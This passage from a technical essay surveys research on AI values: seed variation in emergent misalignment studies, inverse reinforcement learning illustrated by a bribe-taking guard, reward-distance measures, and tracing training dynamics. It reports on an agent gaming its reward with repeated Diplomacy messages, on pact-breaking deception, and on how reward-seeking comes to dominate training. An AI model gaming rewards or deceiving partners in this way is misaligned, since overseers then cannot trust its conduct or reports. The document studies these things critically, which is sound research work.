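Spreading the original 1,000 questions over five runs nearly halves the error in the estimate, while using a hundred times as many questions on one run barely reduces it.

Lanyon and colleagues also derive the most economical balance between the number of runs and the number of questions per run. If training a model costs as much as asking 10,000 questions, the best number of questions per run is $(50/4)\sqrt{10{,}000} = 1{,}250$. Beyond that, the money is better spent on another run than on more questions.

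The formula assumes that each run gets its own random selection of questions. If every model gets the same questions and they happen to be unusually easy, more runs won't correct the error. Repeated answers to one question also provide less information than answers to different questions, because they tend to be alike. For this reason, Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, sampled up to 50 answers per question but treated the question as the unit of analysis.

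If a test has too few questions, its noise can look like variation between runs. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) compared runs with different learning schedules, and the largest difference between their alignment scores shrank as the number of test answers grew. In most cases, a model's misalignment depended on how closely it had fitted the training data, and the schedule made little difference.

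### Variation between runs of language models

Recent experiments suggest that the random seed often changes the size of an effect on a language model's values but less often its direction. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained models on answers to survey questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans disagree. They varied the share of training answers that matched the Democratic view from 0% to 100%. They measured how often a model's answers matched the Democratic view, counting only answers that matched one party's view or the other's. For one Llama model trained on example answers, this score ranged from 0.00 to 0.99, depending on the mixture.

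By comparison, the typical standard deviation across three seeds was 0.012 to 0.076, depending on the model and training method. Chance could easily produce a difference of 0.05 between two runs, but not one as large as the effect of the mixture.

Reinforcement learning sometimes increased the variation, probably because the model learns from answers it samples at random. On two of the three models, the standard deviation was 0.064 when reinforcement learning followed training on example answers, but only 0.023 and 0.012 when training on pairs of better and worse answers replaced reinforcement learning. On the third model, results varied about equally under the two methods.

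Unwanted side effects of training can also vary between runs. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), researchers fine-tuned each model five times, changing only the seed. Fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in every case, but one small Llama model's harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across the runs.

For smaller effects, the random seed can matter as much as the training method. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) found that training a model to answer in a certain style also led it to give more stereotyped answers. The increase was 1.24, 0.57 and 0.66 percentage points with three seeds, and only the first was clearly distinguishable from zero. Retesting one of the models changed its result by just 0.013 points, so the differences between seeds came mostly from training.

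Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, found that the random seed can reverse the direction of an effect. They trained a model to decide when to speak up in a group conversation, using two reward settings. One rewarded only correct decisions, and the other added a bonus when the decision depended on the model's written reasoning. To measure this dependence, they cut the reasoning off halfway in some trials, replaced all of it with neutral text of the same length in others, and compared how many decisions changed.

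Before this training, cutting the reasoning short changed 27.7% of decisions and replacing it with neutral text changed 40.3%. The gap of 12.6 points suggests that the content of the reasoning had some influence. After training, the gaps were:

| Reward | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions only | +4.6 | −7.0 | +11.0 |
| With the bonus | +8.0 | +11.0 | +6.3 |

Each of the six results is statistically significant by itself. A researcher who trained only the second seed of each reward would have concluded that the bonus raised the gap by 18 points. With only the third seeds, the bonus would have appeared to lower it by almost 5. Mendi and Bent therefore treat the training run, not the test item, as the unit for comparing rewards.

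In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task such as writing insecure code makes a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They trained 12 open models with two seeds each and compared them with copies trained on secure code. Two models became significantly more misaligned with both seeds, and three with only one. The size of the effect also varied between seeds. DeepSeek-V3.1 lost 3.06 points on a ten-point scale with one seed and 4.42 with the other.

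Two runs are too few to classify a model with much confidence. A model that becomes misaligned in half of all runs has a 25% chance of doing so in both, and a 25% chance of doing so in neither. Noise in the test also affects the classification. Llama-3.1-70B's loss of 0.99 points with its first seed was not significant, but Qwen3-235B's loss of 1.02 points with the same seed was.

Three runs also give an imprecise estimate of the spread between runs. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), three runs of one training recipe had a standard deviation of 4.4 points, but the 95% confidence interval for that figure ran from 2.3 to 27.7. The spread also depended on the behaviour being measured. All three models always reasoned in Greek, as intended, but the share of answers without the required final line ranged from 3% to 41%.

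Larger models may vary less between seeds, at least before fine-tuning. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the text predictions of models trained with different seeds. Late in training, the larger models' predictions grew more alike again, while the smaller models' never did. But similar predictions don't guarantee similar values after fine-tuning. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, which has 671 billion parameters, was one of the three models that Schreiber and Goldstein found significantly misaligned with only one seed.

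## Working back from conduct to the reward behind it

Outsiders studying a commercial language model can see what it does but usually not the reward its developers used. Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for inferring a reward from conduct. A typical program starts with a candidate reward, works out how an agent maximising it would behave, and adjusts the reward until that behaviour matches the observed conduct.

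An inferred reward that matches an agent's conduct may not be the one behind it, because many rewards can produce the same conduct, as the moral rewards of Tennant and colleagues did with cooperative partners. A reward of zero everywhere fits any conduct, since it makes no action better than another. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that the paper that formally introduced the problem of inferring rewards from conduct in 2000 already acknowledged this ambiguity. Some methods pick the reward under which the observed policy beats its rivals by the widest margin, but nothing in the observed conduct favors that reward over the others that fit. Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025), in *GRACE*, used a language model to write the inferred reward as program code. People can read and check that code, but other rewards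 still fit the same conduct.

### Two guards that refuse for different reasons

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every return by that number, so the best policy stays the same. Potential shaping is a less obvious change with the same property. It gives each situation $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and changes the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ to

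$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over a sequence of situations $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$, the added terms sum to

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + \gamma[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)] + \gamma^2[\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)] + \dots = -\Phi(s_0)$$

because every potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The return changes by an amount that depends on where the agent starts but not on what it does. All policies gain or lose equally, and the best one remains the best.

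Suppose that a border guard can be in three situations: at the desk with a bribe on offer, holding a bribe while an inspector asks questions, or at home, where the shift ends and no more rewards follow. The discount factor is 0.9. A fearful guard earns 8 points for taking the bribe but loses 10 if it then confesses and 20 if it hides the money. Giving "holding a bribe" a potential of −10, and the other situations 0, turns this into the reward of a scrupulous guard:

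| Action | Leads to | Fearful guard's reward | Shaping term | Scrupulous guard's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse the bribe | Home | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accept the bribe | Holding a bribe | 8 | −9 | −1 |
| Confess | Home | −10 | +10 | 0 |
| Hide the money | Home | −20 | +10 | −10 |

For the fearful guard, accepting and then confessing is worth 8 + 0.9 × (−10) = −1, so it refuses. For the scrupulous guard, the same course is worth −1 + 0.9 × 0 = −1, so it also refuses. Either guard would confess if it ended up with a bribe. The fearful guard wants the money but fears the punishment, while for the scrupulous guard taking a bribe is bad in itself. Because both act the same way, a record of these shifts cannot show which guard is which.

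Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that potential shaping preserves the best policy however the world works, and that any other addition to the reward can change the best policy unless one makes further assumptions about the world.

Watching the guards learn may not help either. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that shaping has the same effect on learning as a different set of starting Q-values. If the fearful guard's Q-values for holding a bribe started at −10, it would make the same updates as a scrupulous guard that started from zero.

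### What an agent's mistakes add

An observer of a perfect agent learns which action is best but not by how much. The fearful guard's penalty for hiding the money could be 11 points or a million. A perfect guard also never takes the bribe, so the observer never sees what it would do with one. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues showed in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) that rewards in situations the agent never visits are almost unconstrained. They only have to be low enough that going there isn't worthwhile.

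Imperfect agents can be more informative if their mistakes follow a known pattern. Researchers often assume that an agent chooses each action with probability proportional to $e^{kQ(s,a)}$, where a larger $k$ means fewer mistakes. With $k = 1$, both guards would accept the bribe in 27% of shifts, because accepting is one point worse than refusing and $1/(1+e) \approx 0.27$. An observer who knew $k$ could infer the one-point gap from the 27%.

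Even so, the two guards would make the same mistakes equally often. Skalse and colleagues proved that unlimited data on such an agent's policy cannot determine the potential shaping in its reward, or how the reward for an action is divided among its possible outcomes when the average stays the same. If the observer doesn't know $k$, the scale of the reward is also unknown.

### Values or errors

Knowing the pattern of an agent's mistakes is a strong assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can infer without it. They treated conduct as the product of a reward and a planner, which is whatever turns the reward into a policy, errors included. The observer sees only the policy. For a guard that always refuses bribes, these explanations all fit perfectly:

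- It values refusing bribes, and always does what it values most.
- It values accepting bribes, and always does what it values least.
- It values nothing, and refuses because of a fixed rule.

Observing the guard in more environments wouldn't eliminate any of them, because each can be extended to cover whatever the guard does there.

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that an observer can't identify the right explanation by choosing the simplest one. They measured complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Each of the three explanations above needs a program only slightly longer than one that describes the policy itself, so hardly any explanation could be shorter. A more realistic explanation, such as that the guard cares about its family but underestimates small risks, also has to describe the misjudgement and will probably be longer.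 Reversing both the values and the planner in that explanation gives an opposite one of about the same length.

The argument is partly informal because program length depends on the programming language, and a contrived language could make the realistic explanation the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that the observer must add "normative assumptions" that can't come from observation alone, for example about what counts as a mistake.

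This problem also arises in practice with artificial agents. In the prisoner's dilemma, Tennant and colleagues' selfish agent always defected against tit for tat, to its own detriment. An observer who assumed that the agent planned perfectly would have to conclude that it had a different aim, such as keeping its partner's score low.

To infer an agent's reward, an observer who knew its learning algorithm, discount factor and schedule of random moves could train new agents, some on a selfish reward and others on a spiteful one, and compare their conduct with the original's. The stag hunt would be a better test than the prisoner's dilemma, where both kinds of agent could end up always defecting. In the stag hunt, the selfish agent often learned to cooperate with tit for tat, which a successful spiteful agent would avoid.

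### Changing the world or the discount factor

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of how a change of environment can expose a wrong reward. A user prefers A to B and B to C, but an agent has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. As long as the agent can reach A, it does what the user wants. If A becomes unavailable, it goes to C, the user's least preferred option.

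Whether such a change would separate the two guards depends on what their rewards are attached to. Suppose the inspector leaves, so a guard who takes a bribe goes straight home. If the rewards are for accepting, whatever happens next, the fearful guard gains 8 points and should now accept, while the scrupulous guard loses 1 and should refuse. But if the rewards are for moving from one situation to another, the move from the desk to home with a bribe is new. If it is worth 8 to the fearful guard, the shaping formula makes it worth 8 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 8 to the scrupulous guard too, and both accept.

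The theoretical results differ in the same way. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives conditions under which the conduct of two agents with the same reward in different environments determines that reward up to a constant, provided the reward depends only on the situation and the action. Skalse and colleagues let the reward depend on the next situation too. They proved that conduct in one environment can then leave an action's average reward in another environment completely undetermined wherever the action has different consequences there.

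Changing the discount factor can also make the guards act differently. If $\gamma$ is 0.5 and the rewards in the table stay the same, accepting and then confessing is worth 8 − 5 = 3 to the fearful guard, so it takes the bribe. Doing the same is still worth −1 to the scrupulous guard. An observer may not know the discount factors. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) offers algorithms for inferring them together with a shared reward.

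These comparisons assume that the agents adapt to the new conditions. A guard with a fixed table of Q-values would go on refusing after the inspector had left, whichever reward it was trained on. The observer therefore has to let it continue learning, or compare agents that trained under different conditions. (Experiments that change an agent's incentives face the same choice.)

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

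Researchers sometimes have two rewards and want to know how different they are, for instance when they check an inferred reward against the true one. They could train an agent on each and compare the agents' behavior, but this takes a lot of computation, and a difference might come from a failure of training. Comparing the rewards' numbers directly doesn't work, because the two guards' rewards look very different but produce the same behavior. The solution is to remove the differences that can't affect behavior before comparing the rewards.

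Gleave and colleagues do this with a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It first converts each reward into a standard form:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\bigl[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\bigr]$$

Capital letters stand for situations and actions drawn at random. If shaping adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the first term, the change in the averages cancels it exactly. EPIC then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two rewards' standard forms, which removes any difference of scale, and takes $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$ as the distance. Equivalent rewards are at distance 0 and opposite ones at distance 1.

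EPIC doesn't require knowledge of how the world works, but the moves it draws at random include impossible ones, such as going from home straight to holding a bribe. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that a learned reward can be inaccurate for such moves because they are so unlike its training data.

Skalse, Farnik and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, proposed a family of distances that take the workings of the world into account. One version replaces each reward with the advantage of each action for an agent that acts at random:

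$$c(R)(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[R(s,a,S') + \gamma V(S')\bigr] - V(s)$$

Here $V(s)$ is the return that a random agent can expect from situation $s$. The result is the same for both guards: 2.75 for refusing, −2.75 for accepting, 5 for confessing and −5 for hiding the money. The next step is to divide each set of numbers by its overall size, which removes the scale, and then measure the distance between the two sets. Here that distance is 0.

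A STARC distance between two rewards is zero exactly when they rank all policies in the same order. A small distance guarantees that maximising one reward loses little under the other, while a large distance means that the loss can be large. In a test on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random worlds, one STARC distance had a correlation of 0.856 with the actual loss, compared with 0.778 for EPIC. Estimates are rougher in larger worlds. In a simulated control task, the estimated distance between two equivalent rewards was 0.90 instead of 0, although the distance to the opposite reward was larger, at 1.71.

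Two agents can differ morally even when the distance between their rewards is small. If the fearful guard's bribe were worth 12 points instead of 8, the guard would accept it, but the new reward would be only 0.35 from the old one, on a scale that runs to 2. If both rewards also included a 90-point penalty for shooting someone, at the desk or during questioning, the distance would fall to about 0.04, even if neither guard ever shot anyone.

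### Inferring the rewards of language models

Language models trained with a penalty for drifting from their starting point are a favourable case. If training reaches the optimum of the usual objective, the reward for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

where $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty, and $c(x)$ is the same for every answer to the prompt. Suppose that training raises the probability of one answer from 10% to 40% and lowers another's from 30% to 15%. The reward for the first answer must then be higher by $\beta(\ln 4 - \ln 0.5)$, or about $2.08\beta$.

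This reward describes only how training changed the model's dispositions. If a model refused to help with fraud 99% of the time both before and after training, the formula shows no preference for refusing. The ambiguity also returns when one tries to assign the reward to individual words. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) shows that the log-probability of each token (a word or part of a word) in a fine-tuned model is the sum of a reward and a shaping term.

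Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tried to recover a known reward from two small models that they had trained to avoid toxic language. For each model, they fitted a reward that scored non-toxic outputs from the trained version above toxic outputs from the original. The fitted reward classified sentences as toxic or non-toxic with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger. These results are less impressive than they sound, because the examples used to fit the reward had already been selected by toxicity.

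As a further check, they trained new models on the inferred rewards. The smaller model's rate of toxic output was 12.4% before training on either reward, 6.7% after training on the true reward and 6.2% after training on the inferred one. For the larger model, the rates were 23.7%, 22.2% and 22.3%. The true reward had little effect on that model, so there was little for the inferred reward to reproduce.

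Joselowitz and colleagues ran the fitting 60 times for the smaller model and got 60 different rewards. Eight of these classified sentences about equally well, but some mainly penalised toxic language and others mainly rewarded its absence. Joselowitz and colleagues saw this variety as a strength that reflects differences in human preferences. But a single classifier had supplied the true reward, so the ambiguity of the method better explains the variety.

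Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, estimated a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single reward, using models with up to 8 billion parameters. They added the evidence in five rounds, and the distribution narrowed each time. A model trained on the average reward after the first round learned to avoid toxicity by writing incoherent fragments. Rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as the true reward did, without this fault. However, the method considers only rewards that are weighted sums of fixed text features, so the distribution can narrow around the best reward of this form even if the true reward takes a different form.

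Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed checks in *IR³*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model separately on each of five known reward models. For each trained model, they fitted a separate network to pick out its answer from a set that also contained four answers from the original Llama model. The rewards inferred this way ranked answers much as the true ones did, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.89. GPT-4 preferred new models trained on the inferred rewards to those trained on the true rewards in 46% to 49% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no overall preference.

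Retraining shows that an inferred reward can reproduce the conduct, but any equivalent reward would pass the same test. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity and aim only for a reward that explains the change in behaviour. They also used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into many features, to split the inferred reward into parts that people can name. For a model that had learned to write long answers, they found 22 suspicious features, associated with habits such as restating points and adding unnecessary caveats. Finding these features requires roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of the fault, so the method is less useful for faults that nobody has anticipated.

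## Following changes in conduct during training

Comparing a model before and after training leaves open when its conduct changed and what changed it. Reinforcement learning makes these questions easier to answer, because the agent learns from batches of its own episodes. A developer who saves the batches has a dated sample of the agent's conduct from every stage. Tracing a tendency through this record takes four steps:

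1. Sample episodes from each stage of training.
2. Describe them in a form that allows comparison, such as counts of particular acts or short summaries.
3. Form a hypothesis about what changed, such as "the guard asks for bribes more often as training goes on".
4. Test whether the hypothesis helps to tell early episodes from late ones.

The last step guards against coincidence. If a researcher checks 1,000 descriptions unrelated to training, about 50 will appear to change at the usual 5% significance level.

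### Twenty-five batches of Diplomacy

In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) followed these steps with Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory. In the "full-press" version, the players also negotiate and can break their promises. The team trained Qwen3-235B, an open language model, in two runs of 25 training steps each, with 128 games per step. The 6,400 games cost about $30,000. The model's score kept improving in one run and levelled off in the other.

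The agent was rewarded mostly for gaining territory, and the reward included no term for honesty. The agent gained or lost 1 point for each supply centre (a territory that counts towards victory) it took or lost, with a bonus of 0.2 for each centre above its starting number. It also earned 0.02 points for each message it sent while players were moving their units, and lost 0.1 for a badly formed command.

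To look for changes, the team took 36 games from each step of the successful run and described them in two ways. The first used a sparse autoencoder with about 262,000 features, built for Gemma 3. This separate model read the transcripts, so the features describe the agent's words and not its internal workings. The team looked for features whose activity rose or fell over training, then had a language model describe them and group those with similar meanings. The second method used only language models. One summarised each game and then each batch, and another proposed 14 hypotheses from the batch summaries.

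The features captured details of style. For example, the agent increasingly adopted the persona of Napoleon, and features for empires and royal titles rose sharply at step 13. Keyword counts showed a similar trend. The summaries captured broader strategy, such as a growing focus on attacking Germany.

To test a hypothesis, the team showed language models two excerpts of 250 tokens, one from the first five batches and one from the last five, and asked which came later. The models answered once without the hypothesis and once with it. A hypothesis held up if it significantly improved their accuracy. The team also asked three developers of the Diplomacy environment to rate hypotheses, and gave 32 volunteers the same task as the language models:

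| Source of hypotheses | Held up with language models | Rated helpful by developers | Rated clear by developers | Improved volunteers' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grouped features | 26 of 29 | 85% | 83% | 7 of 12 |
| Single features | 9 of 20 | 63% | 72% | not tested |
| Summaries | 3 of 14 | 90% | 86% | 1 of 6 |

The developers liked the hypotheses from summaries best, yet those did worst in both tests. Without a hypothesis, the volunteers were right about 48% of the time, no better than guessing. A hypothesis about dividing the map into spheres of influence raised this to 100%, while one about the agent having less trouble with its tools lowered it to zero. These figures are rough, because each hypothesis had only five pairs of excerpts and, on average, no more than about 15 answers. But the volunteers were less accurate with ten of the 18 hypotheses than with none.

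This is partly because the excerpts were short. Some pairs for the foreign-language hypothesis contained no foreign words, and 250 tokens may be too few to show a change of strategy.

### What the excerpt test measures

The figure of 26 out of 29 is less impressive than it looks because of how the team chose the excerpts. For a behaviour that supposedly increased, they took the late excerpt from passages where the behaviour occurred but chose the early excerpt at random, so a hypothesis can pass the test even if the behaviour was equally common throughout.

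Suppose the guard says "good morning" in 10% of excerpts throughout training. A judge who has been told that greetings increase will pick the excerpt with a greeting as the later one, and will guess if both have one. The selected late excerpt always has a greeting and the random early one has a 10% chance of one, so the judge is right 95% of the time. If both excerpts were random, the judge would be right only half the time.

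Random excerpts have the opposite weakness. If greetings really rose from 10% to 30% of excerpts, a judge who knew this would be right only 60% of the time, because most pairs would have a greeting in both excerpts or in neither. With 50 pairs, that would be hard to distinguish from guessing.

Yan and colleagues did try random excerpts for single features and summaries, and found average gains of 7 and 8 points, close to those with selected excerpts. They report no such comparison for the grouped features. The evidence that the grouped behaviours became more common therefore comes mainly from their correlation with the training step and from the keyword counts. The excerpt test adds that a reader can recognise the behaviour from its description. (The counts for the other two sources are also puzzling, since none of the examples that the paper lists from either is significant at the 5% level.)

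The hypotheses of most moral interest had little support. One single feature concerned proposing pacts while secretly planning to attack the same players, but its gain in accuracy was far from significant. One hypothesis from the summaries was that the agent became more deceptive, but volunteers who read it were right only 25% of the time. Neither result shows that deception stayed constant, because an excerpt rarely contains both a promise and the move that breaks it. A better measure would match each promise with the agent's later orders in the same game and count the broken promises in each batch. The saved games contain everything this requires, including the agent's private reasoning and diary, which could help distinguish a planned betrayal from a change of mind.

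### A failed run and a habit that spread

The two runs earned similar rewards until step 9. But from step 6, the successful run's games showed more activity in a feature associated with the command that ends a phase of the game. The agent in the failed run never learned to use this command properly. From step 6, a classifier using 20 features could also distinguish the runs. Given one game from each, it ranked them correctly more than 80% of the time.

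Yan and colleagues suggest that developers could use such signals to catch a bad run early. However, they looked for the signal after they knew which run had failed. Any two runs will differ somehow by step 6, and it would take more runs to learn which differences predict failure. The command is a plausible predictor because an agent that can't end a phase can't play well.

In the successful run, the agent also learned to send the same message repeatedly, because fifty messages earned a full point, as much as a supply centre. Surprisingly, it also began to write duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. Both habits became more frequent late in training, and a simple search for repeated text confirmed the pattern. Yan and colleagues conclude that a habit learned by exploiting the reward can spread to similar acts that earn no reward. If this happens with moral conduct too, checking only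 the acts that the reward covers would miss part of what the agent has learned.

The team also tested ten of the behaviours on a model that had not trained on the game, by describing them in its instructions. The model played France in ten games and scored 43.65 on average, 14% higher than its average of 38.20 in ten games with the ordinary instructions. The paper reports a p-value of 0.006, but its test statistic of 2.91 matches 20 games per condition. With ten, the same averages and spreads give a statistic of 2.06 and a p-value of about 0.054. The added descriptions probably helped, but the evidence is weaker than reported, and the experiment can't show which of the ten behaviours made the difference.

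### When a language model's expressed values form

A record of training episodes is less useful for values that the training tasks seldom bring up. Researchers can instead put the same questions to every checkpoint, which also ensures that a change in the answers doesn't come from a change in the situations. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, did this with 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether to stop immigration. They sampled five answers to each question, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral towards the topic. Averaging these gives $v_t(s)$, the probability of stance $s$ on a topic at checkpoint $t$. They then measured the size and speed of each change:

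$$\text{drift magnitude} = v_{\text{end}}(s) - v_{\text{start}}(s), \qquad \text{drift time} = \frac{\text{steps until } v_t(s) \text{ is near its extreme}}{\text{total steps}}$$

"Near" means within the 95% confidence interval of the highest or lowest value that the stance reaches during that stage.

The team trained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, first on example answers and then on pairs of better and worse answers. The choice of examples strongly affected the models' stances. Training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, raised one Llama model's probability of a neutral stance on immigration by 0.38, and most of this change took only 9% of the training steps. Training on Alpaca, a synthetic collection of tasks, barely changed the probability of a neutral stance but raised that of a supportive one by 0.15. The data leaned the same way,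 with about 72% of the relevant WildChat examples neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca supportive, although both collections are meant to teach models to follow instructions.

For the second stage, the team compared three algorithms. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is a reinforcement learning algorithm and uses a reward model. DPO (direct preference optimisation) learns directly from the pairs. SimPO does too, but it makes no comparison with the starting model and aims only for a fixed margin between the better and worse answers. On UltraFeedback, a popular set of pairs, the probability of a supportive stance changed as follows:

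| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Immigration | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Climate change | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |

Bhatia and colleagues describe these changes as minimal and conclude that example answers largely set a model's values. That fits DPO better than the other two, since a rise of 0.27 is larger than the rise in support for immigration that came from Alpaca. They also point out that the drift times were short, but a short drift time means little when the drift is small, because a stance that hardly moves is near its extreme from the start.

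They attribute the limited change to the fact that the better and worse answers in such data usually differ in style, not values. To test this, they generated pairs of answers to 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and the other opposing it. When training favoured the supportive answers, support for immigration rose by 0.53 with DPO and 0.15 with SimPO, but didn't change with PPO. When training favoured the opposing answers, DPO moved the model only partway towards opposition.

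The lack of contrast in ordinary data therefore can't fully explain PPO's stability. The team attributes this stability to the penalty for drifting from the starting model, and found larger changes when they reduced the penalty's weight. The Diplomacy runs had no such penalty, which may help explain why the agent's manner changed so much in 25 steps.

All of this concerns the values a model expresses. A model that condemns bribery when asked about it might still accept a bribe when playing a border guard. Researchers would need episodes in which the model can act to see whether its answers and its conduct change together.

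### Attributing a change to particular episodes

Once researchers know when a tendency changed, they can ask which episodes changed it. The most direct method is to remove an episode, repeat the training and compare the results, but doing this for thousands of episodes would be far too expensive. A common approximation uses the fact that each update is a sum of contributions from individual episodes. If $g_i$ is the contribution of episode $i$, $\eta$ the learning rate and $f$ a measure of the tendency, such as the log-probability of accepting a bribe, then

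$$\text{influence of episode } i \approx \eta\, \nabla f(\theta) \cdot g_i$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. The influence is positive if the episode pushed the weights in a direction that strengthens the tendency.

Suppose that a guard has a single weight, the log-odds of accepting a bribe, and currently accepts half of them. In a simple version of reinforcement learning, an acceptance pushes this weight up by half of its score relative to the batch average, and a refusal pushes it down by half. Four shifts might contribute the following:

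| Shift | Score relative to average | Push towards accepting |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts a bribe and gets away with it | +3 | +1.5 |
| Accepts a bribe and is arrested | −5 | −2.5 |
| Refuses a bribe | +1 | −0.5 |
| Refuses a bribe | +1 | −0.5 |

The total is −2, so the guard becomes more honest. The other three pushes add up to +0.5, so the shift with the arrest reversed the direction of the update. Its full influence was larger, because it also lowered the average. Recalculating the average without that shift puts the two refusals below average and changes the total to +1.33.

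*A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) introduced this kind of attribution for reinforcement learning in which the agent keeps collecting its own data. Its method scores each record from an episode by how much it influences the policy update in the same round of PPO. The scores can reveal records that harm training, and filtering them out lets the agent learn from fewer episodes.

A later paper, *RL-IF* (2026), criticises such methods for stopping at a single round. It defines an episode's influence as the difference that leaving it out would make after several rounds. It separates this influence into an optimisation effect, which comes through the updates themselves, and a sampling effect, which arises because a changed agent collects different data.

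The guard example shows why the sampling effect matters. Without the arrest, the guard would accept more bribes in the next round and would probably be arrested then. It might end up equally honest a little later, so the first arrest would have had a large influence on one update but almost none on the outcome. But if an early arrest stops the guard from taking bribes altogether, the guard never discovers that nobody patrols at night, and that one episode has a lasting effect that isn't visible in its own round.

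*RL-IF* estimates these effects with another approximation instead of retraining. Retraining the guard without any of the arrests would test the estimate better than leaving out just one, because a single episode's effect is usually too small to distinguish from the variation between runs.

### Why a trait spreads

Attribution explains one run at a time, while Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) looks for general laws that describe which traits training makes more common. Teun van der Weij and co-authors from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research call their framework Trait Selection Decomposition. It expresses the pressures of training as measurable quantities, and they tested it on several kinds of reinforcement learning.

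Biologists have a simple equation for how a trait spreads under selection, and it serves as a first approximation here. Let $p$ be the share of episodes in which the agent shows the trait, $R_1$ the average reward of those episodes and $R_0$ the average reward of the rest. Then, with time in suitable units,

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p(1-p)(R_1 - R_0)$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ makes a trait spread slowly while it is rare. If a trait appears in 1% of episodes and earns half a point more, it takes 9.2 units of time to reach 50%, where it spreads 25 times as fast as at the start. A trait that begins at one episode in 10,000 takes only twice as long to reach 50%. A trait can therefore seem to appear suddenly between two checkpoints even though its advantage in reward never changed.

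The right-hand side is also the covariance between the trait and the reward, so a trait can spread without raising the reward itself if it tends to occur in episodes that score well. This could explain the duplicate diary entries in Diplomacy. The algorithm in that study scores each game as a whole and reinforces everything the agent did in a game that beat its group's average. Suppose that 4 of 16 games contain repeated messages worth an extra point, and that repeated diary entries occur in three of those four games and in one of the other twelve. Games with repeated entries then score 0.75 extra points on average, and the others 0.08, so the diary habit would spread along with the messages. Alternatively, the network may have learned a general tendency to repeat itself, as Yan and colleagues suggest. Checking whether the two habits occurred in the same games early in training would help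 to decide between these explanations.

An earlier essay, *Physics of RL*, adds learning to the equation to study reward-seeking, which means choosing what the agent expects its grader to reward. In its model, an agent can approach each task by reasoning about the grader or by using task-specific skills. Both approaches improve with practice and can eventually earn full reward, so neither has a permanent advantage. Reward-seeking wins if it works better at first and the task-specific skills improve slowly, or if it improves fast enough to catch up. An early lead brings more practice, which extends the lead, as with the Q-values of agents in the prisoner's dilemma.

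Training on more tasks favors reward-seeking if it carries over between tasks better than the specific skills do. According to the essay, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the tasks have to be for it to take over. However, training in the essay runs until nothing changes, so the amount of training isn't fixed.

Apollo Research and its co-authors do make a prediction for fixed compute: more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose that an agent trains for 1,000 episodes, divided equally between tasks. A trick that works in only one task gets practice only there. A general strategy also benefits from practice in the other tasks, at half the rate:

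| Number of tasks | Practice for a task-specific trick | Effective practice for a general strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 100 | 550 |
| 100 | 10 | 505 |

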